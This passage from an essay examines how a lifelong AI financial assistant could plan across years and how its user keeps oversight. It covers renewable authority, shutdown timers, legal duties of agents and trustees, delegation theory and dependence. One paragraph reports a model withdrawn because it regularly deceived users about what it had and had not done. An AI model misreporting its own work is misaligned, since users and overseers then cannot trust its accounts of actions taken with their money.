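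Every January, this assistant would decline anything that pays off slowly, such as the course. If the traveller could take a similar course every five years over a forty-year career, and each cost $3,000 and returned $6,000, the assistant would turn down all eight, and she would lose out on $24,000. It would also put nothing into her pension while she was working, because she couldn't spend the money that year, so she could reach seventy with no savings even though each year's plan was sensible.

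An assistant can replan often and still look far ahead, though. Every January, it could make a four-year plan but carry out only the first year, an approach engineers call receding-horizon control. With that horizon, it would buy the course at once. The user could still correct its plans every January, but by then she would have paid for the course. How easily she can correct the assistant therefore depends on what each step commits her to, as well as on how far ahead it plans.

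An assistant can also make a longer plan and ask for her consent at fixed intervals. Suppose it makes a thirty-year savings plan and asks her every January whether to continue. It puts $2,000 into savings at the end of each year and can choose between two accounts. The first pays 5% and lets her withdraw at any time. The second pays 6% but charges $4,000 if she withdraws within ten years. After ten years, the first holds about $25,156 and the second about $26,362, a difference of $1,206.

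The second account is worse if the chance that she will want the money early is above about 23%, ignoring the small extra interest she would earn before withdrawing. An assistant that assumes its plan will run to the end puts that chance at zero and picks the second account. The following January it asks whether she wants to continue, but by then leaving would cost twice what she has saved, so a "yes" would be weak evidence that she still likes the plan. At every renewal, the assistant should tell her what stopping would cost and how much that cost has risen since the last renewal.

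A third design lets the assistant manage this year's spending but requires separate approval before it sets anything aside for later. The assistant then presents its long-range forecasts to the user as proposals. For example, it could tell her that a $1,000 emergency reserve is worth about $1,220 to her over the next three years and ask whether she wants one. This design also needs a limit on the total set aside, because ten reserves of $300 each take as much from her travel as the course does.

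| Design | What happens to the course | How the user corrects the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year plans, remade every year | the assistant never buys it | she changes next year's plan | it neglects whatever pays off slowly |
| Long plan with yearly consent | the assistant buys it if she agreed to count at least three later years | she refuses to renew | early steps can make refusing expensive |
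| One-year plans with approved reserves | the assistant asks her for $3,000 | she turns down the reserve | she may approve without reading |

These designs work well together. Someone who wants lifelong help with her finances could let the assistant plan her spending a year at a time. She could approve an emergency fund separately and agree to a thirty-year plan only for her pension, which needs a long horizon, unlike almost everything in her grocery budget.

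### Authority that expires

OpenAI's Model Spec allows assistants to work independently on long or open-ended tasks only within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The October 2025 version says a scope should define which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data exposed), and when the assistant must pause to ask. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, which limits how long the assistant can operate before pausing for reauthorisation or winding down its work.

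"Run my life well" has no end point, so under this rule an always-on assistant could accept it only if someone reauthorised the assistant from time to time. The rule sets no maximum interval, so a forty-year timer would satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. The right interval depends on how much damage the assistant could do before the next renewal. A year might suit an assistant that pays bills from an account holding $2,000, but one that can sell the user's home should need approval for that sale whenever it happens.

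A time limit on the assistant's authority need not shorten the period it plans over. An assistant authorized for one year can still recommend a pension contribution that pays off in thirty years.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the user doesn't reply. If silence counts as consent, the timer achieves little, because people who are busy or have stopped paying attention stay enrolled. If the assistant stops acting, it may miss a rent payment. It would be better for the assistant to give up most of its powers but keep paying a short list of bills she had approved, such as rent and insurance, for perhaps three months. It could use that time to contact someone she had named.

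A user's silence may also mean that she is seriously ill. Holtman adds an automatic stop to one of his designs, partly to protect people if those overseeing the agent become incapacitated. In a lifelong financial assistant, the same stop would cut off help when the user needs it most. Only another person with authority to renew the mandate or take over can resolve that conflict, and the law has long provided ways to appoint such a person.

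### What the law asks of people

A *power of attorney* is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for her. In a *trust*, an owner transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for the benefit of others or the owner. In a *guardianship*, a court gives someone authority over an adult who can't manage her own affairs. Some American states call a guardian of property a conservator. The rules vary by country and state. The table is based on American model laws, which many states have adopted with changes.

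| | Power of attorney | Trust | Guardianship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | the agent keeps records and shows them on request | the trustee normally reports at least once a year | the guardian reports regularly to the court |
| Revocation | the principal can revoke it while she has capacity | depends on the terms | only the court can end it, though the adult can ask it to |
| Incapacity | it continues if it is *durable* | it continues | it begins |
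| Death | it ends | it can continue | it ends |

All three impose a duty of loyalty, which means people with this authority must act for the other person's benefit and not their own. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law from 2006, an agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. The agent's own preferences don't count, so a patient nephew who managed his aunt's money couldn't put her on a tight budget merely because he would have chosen one for himself.

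Under the Act, an agent also can't give away the principal's property, change who will inherit it or pass his authority to someone else unless the document expressly allows it, even if it grants him authority to do everything she could do. A mandate to an assistant could work the same way. "Run my life well" would cover paying bills and booking appointments, but not selling a home, ending a lease or changing a will, even if the assistant was confident that doing so would help.

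Adults under guardianship have lost the most control over their affairs, yet even their helpers are expected to try to become less necessary. Under a 2017 American model law, a conservator manages the property of an adult who can't, and his plan must describe any steps he will take to develop or restore her ability to manage it herself. Companies that sell AI assistants by subscription have no such duty, and they have a commercial reason to keep users dependent.

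The law also lets people use a trust to govern property for decades after they die. But a trust has named trustees and beneficiaries who can complain, and courts can remove a trustee for a serious breach. An assistant that kept managing a dead user's money on the basis of an old chat message would have none of these safeguards. At a minimum, a lifelong mandate should end at death, and the assistant should then hand its records to the executor.

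### Where an AI service differs

An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent or trustee itself. A company could take on the role, but a person who subscribes to an assistant normally has only a service contract, and the company may be able to change its prices, terms or features. A nephew with a power of attorney can become less trustworthy too, but a company carries the added risk that another firm could buy it.

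One provider also has a harder time guaranteeing loyalty to each of its millions of users. OpenAI gives looking for flats within someone's budget as an example of what a dot can do. If two users want the same flat, the provider's assistants are negotiating for both of them. A human agent would have to avoid this conflict of interest or disclose it. The assistants could keep their users' information separate, but the users would still need to know that one company was serving both.

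The user's assistant will also change while she keeps the same service, because companies replace models every few months. A new model may have a different default horizon. Suppose the traveller's assistant switches from a model that weights each later year at 0.75 to one that weights it at 0.90. The assistant would have declined the course last year but recommends it this year, although neither the facts nor her wishes have changed.

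She can reduce this risk by keeping her preferred horizon in a written mandate that passes from one model to the next. The provider could also test each new model by rerunning, say, fifty of her past decisions. It should show her any that the new model would make differently before that model starts spending her money.

A company may also stop offering the service, since few technology products last as long as a pension. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, recalls earlier digital assistants, including Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana, that never delivered what people hoped for. If a human trustee goes bankrupt, his creditors generally can't take the trust's property, and a court can appoint someone else. A user whose provider fails may still own her savings but lose the records, schedules and unfinished negotiations that the plan depended on. Any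 lifelong service should therefore keep her assets in accounts in her own name and regularly give her a copy of its plans that another assistant or a person can use.

A more basic problem with the duty to keep accounts is that an assistant usually reports on its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI caught the problem before release and used GPT-6 Astra for dots. Because an assistant can misreport its work, the user needs evidence from other sources, such as statements that come directly from her bank. Muse's audit trail helps only if something other than Muse records the actions.

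### Why some areas are safer to delegate than a whole life

A result in decision theory helps explain why a broad mandate requires so much more trust than several narrow ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when a person should let an agent decide for her. The paper considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its *reach*, the options available to it.

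They assume that both the person and the agent maximise expected utility, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, though the person may be uncertain about them. They prove that if she would be willing to hand over every decision in a sufficiently varied set, she must expect to agree with the agent's choices if she learned exactly what it believes and values. More precisely, whenever she would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. This condition demands near-perfect alignment. Superior knowledge alone isn't enough, because a sufficiently varied set will include some choices where the difference in values matters.

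A difference in planning horizon is enough to break the condition. Suppose the traveller and her assistant agree on every fact, but she weights each year 0.75 times as much as the year before, and the assistant weights it 0.90 times as much. The extra income from a course with the same returns is then worth $2,746 at her weighting and $4,423 at the assistant's. If the course is priced between those amounts, the assistant would buy it and she wouldn't. If she asks the assistant to run her whole life, it will eventually face such a choice. She could still let it choose her flights, even if their discount factors differed much more, because the cost and the benefit fall within the same year.

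An example adapted from Herrmann and colleagues shows how a small difference in values can outweigh better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Always opening it gets her 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values and chose for her, she would get about 2.33 on average. But if he overvalues every opened box by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the rest of the time, she gets only about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

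Better access can have the opposite effect. In another example, Alice can reach three boxes, while Bob can reach those and two more that always pay. If they face each available box equally often and open only those worth opening, she averages about 0.67 per decision and he averages 1.9. She would still gain by hiring him for a fee of 1 per decision, even though he would rather take the fee than let her keep it. Similarly, an assistant that can compare hundreds of internet tariffs may be worth using even if it costs more than the user would like.

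More access can also lead to worse decisions. An assistant that can use the traveller's credit, and not just her $12,000, can borrow $20,000 to fund a plan. Each extra permission therefore needs its own justification, even if the assistant has done well so far.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn through experience which decisions to delegate, although this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A user can let an assistant negotiate fifty bills and compare the results with her own, but she will probably retire only once. If the assistant does well on bills, she learns that it can find cheaper tariffs, but little about how it would weigh her interests in her sixties against those in her eighties.

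The theorem concerns ideally rational agents, which current AI systems are not. It also doesn't forbid anyone from delegating everything. A person may reasonably let an assistant make thousands of choices for her, even if she would have made some of them differently. But she would then be accepting known losses for convenience, and the assistant shouldn't treat her acceptance as proof that it shares her values.

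### Dependence and the right to leave

Adults have a strong claim to delegate broadly. Many people let a spouse handle all the money or an accountant handle all the tax, and they may spend the time they save on things they care about more. Someone who finds financial planning miserable gives up little by never doing it again. Refusing to do it for her because she ought to manage her own life would be paternalistic. Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

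Her continued consent depends on her being able to withdraw it, but the arrangement can gradually weaken that ability. If taking back her finances would require three hours of work in the first year and sixty in the tenth, she is less likely to do it in the tenth, even if her contractual right to leave hasn't changed. By then she may have forgotten which accounts she has, lost touch with her accountant, and come to doubt her own judgement. All of this can happen without the assistant resisting dismissal.

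*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study of conversations with Claude, offers some evidence on how often people rely on an assistant in troubling ways. The researchers used language models to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. They also rated circumstances that make these outcomes more likely.

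| What the ratings covered | Conversations with a severe rating |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | about 1 in 6,000 |
| A vulnerable user | about 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to Claude | about 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | about 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority over oneself | about 1 in 3,900 |

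Milder forms were much more common, at between about 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The severe rates are low, but in a service with 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 2,500 would be 4,000 conversations a day showing severe dependency. The ratings mostly concern potential harm rather than harm the researchers confirmed, so that figure is not a count of people the assistant had made worse off.

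A user also can't work out her lifetime risk from these figures. Troubling conversations are probably concentrated among certain people, so she can't multiply 1 in 2,500 by the roughly 146,000 conversations she would have by talking to an assistant ten times a day for forty years. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could miss dependence on a steward that grows over years of healthy-looking exchanges, such as approving each month's bills. Measuring that would require following the same people and periodically testing what they could still do without the assistant.

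Users also tended to rate conversations with the potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. If a yearly consent check asks only whether the user is satisfied, some of the people who most need to reconsider could therefore give the most positive answers. It would be more informative to ask the user to name her main accounts, say roughly how much she saves, and describe how she would manage if the service ended next month.

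She could also practise managing without the assistant. Once a year, it could stop for a week while she paid her own bills and followed its handover notes. If she couldn't log in to her bank, she would find out while help was still available. Some users would reasonably object. A retired person who has been happy not to think about tax law for twenty years has no obvious need to learn it again for the sake of her autonomy.

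But she doesn't have to be able to do the work herself, as long as she can understand roughly what the assistant is doing, tell it to stop, and have someone competent take over. She could name her daughter under a durable power of attorney and have the assistant rehearse the handover with the daughter instead. The daughter could then act if her mother lost capacity, when the mother's own practice wouldn't help. She should be free to consult a different assistant without having to ask the first one for access.

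An assistant asked to look after someone's finances for life can therefore agree, provided that it plans as far ahead as she wants, asks her to renew its authority at fixed intervals, and makes it easy for her to stop using it. If stopping becomes harder, the assistant should take on less until she or the person she has named can manage without it. It should agree to less when asked to "run my life well". It can take over particular areas as it earns her trust in each, and let her decide how much of her life it runs.
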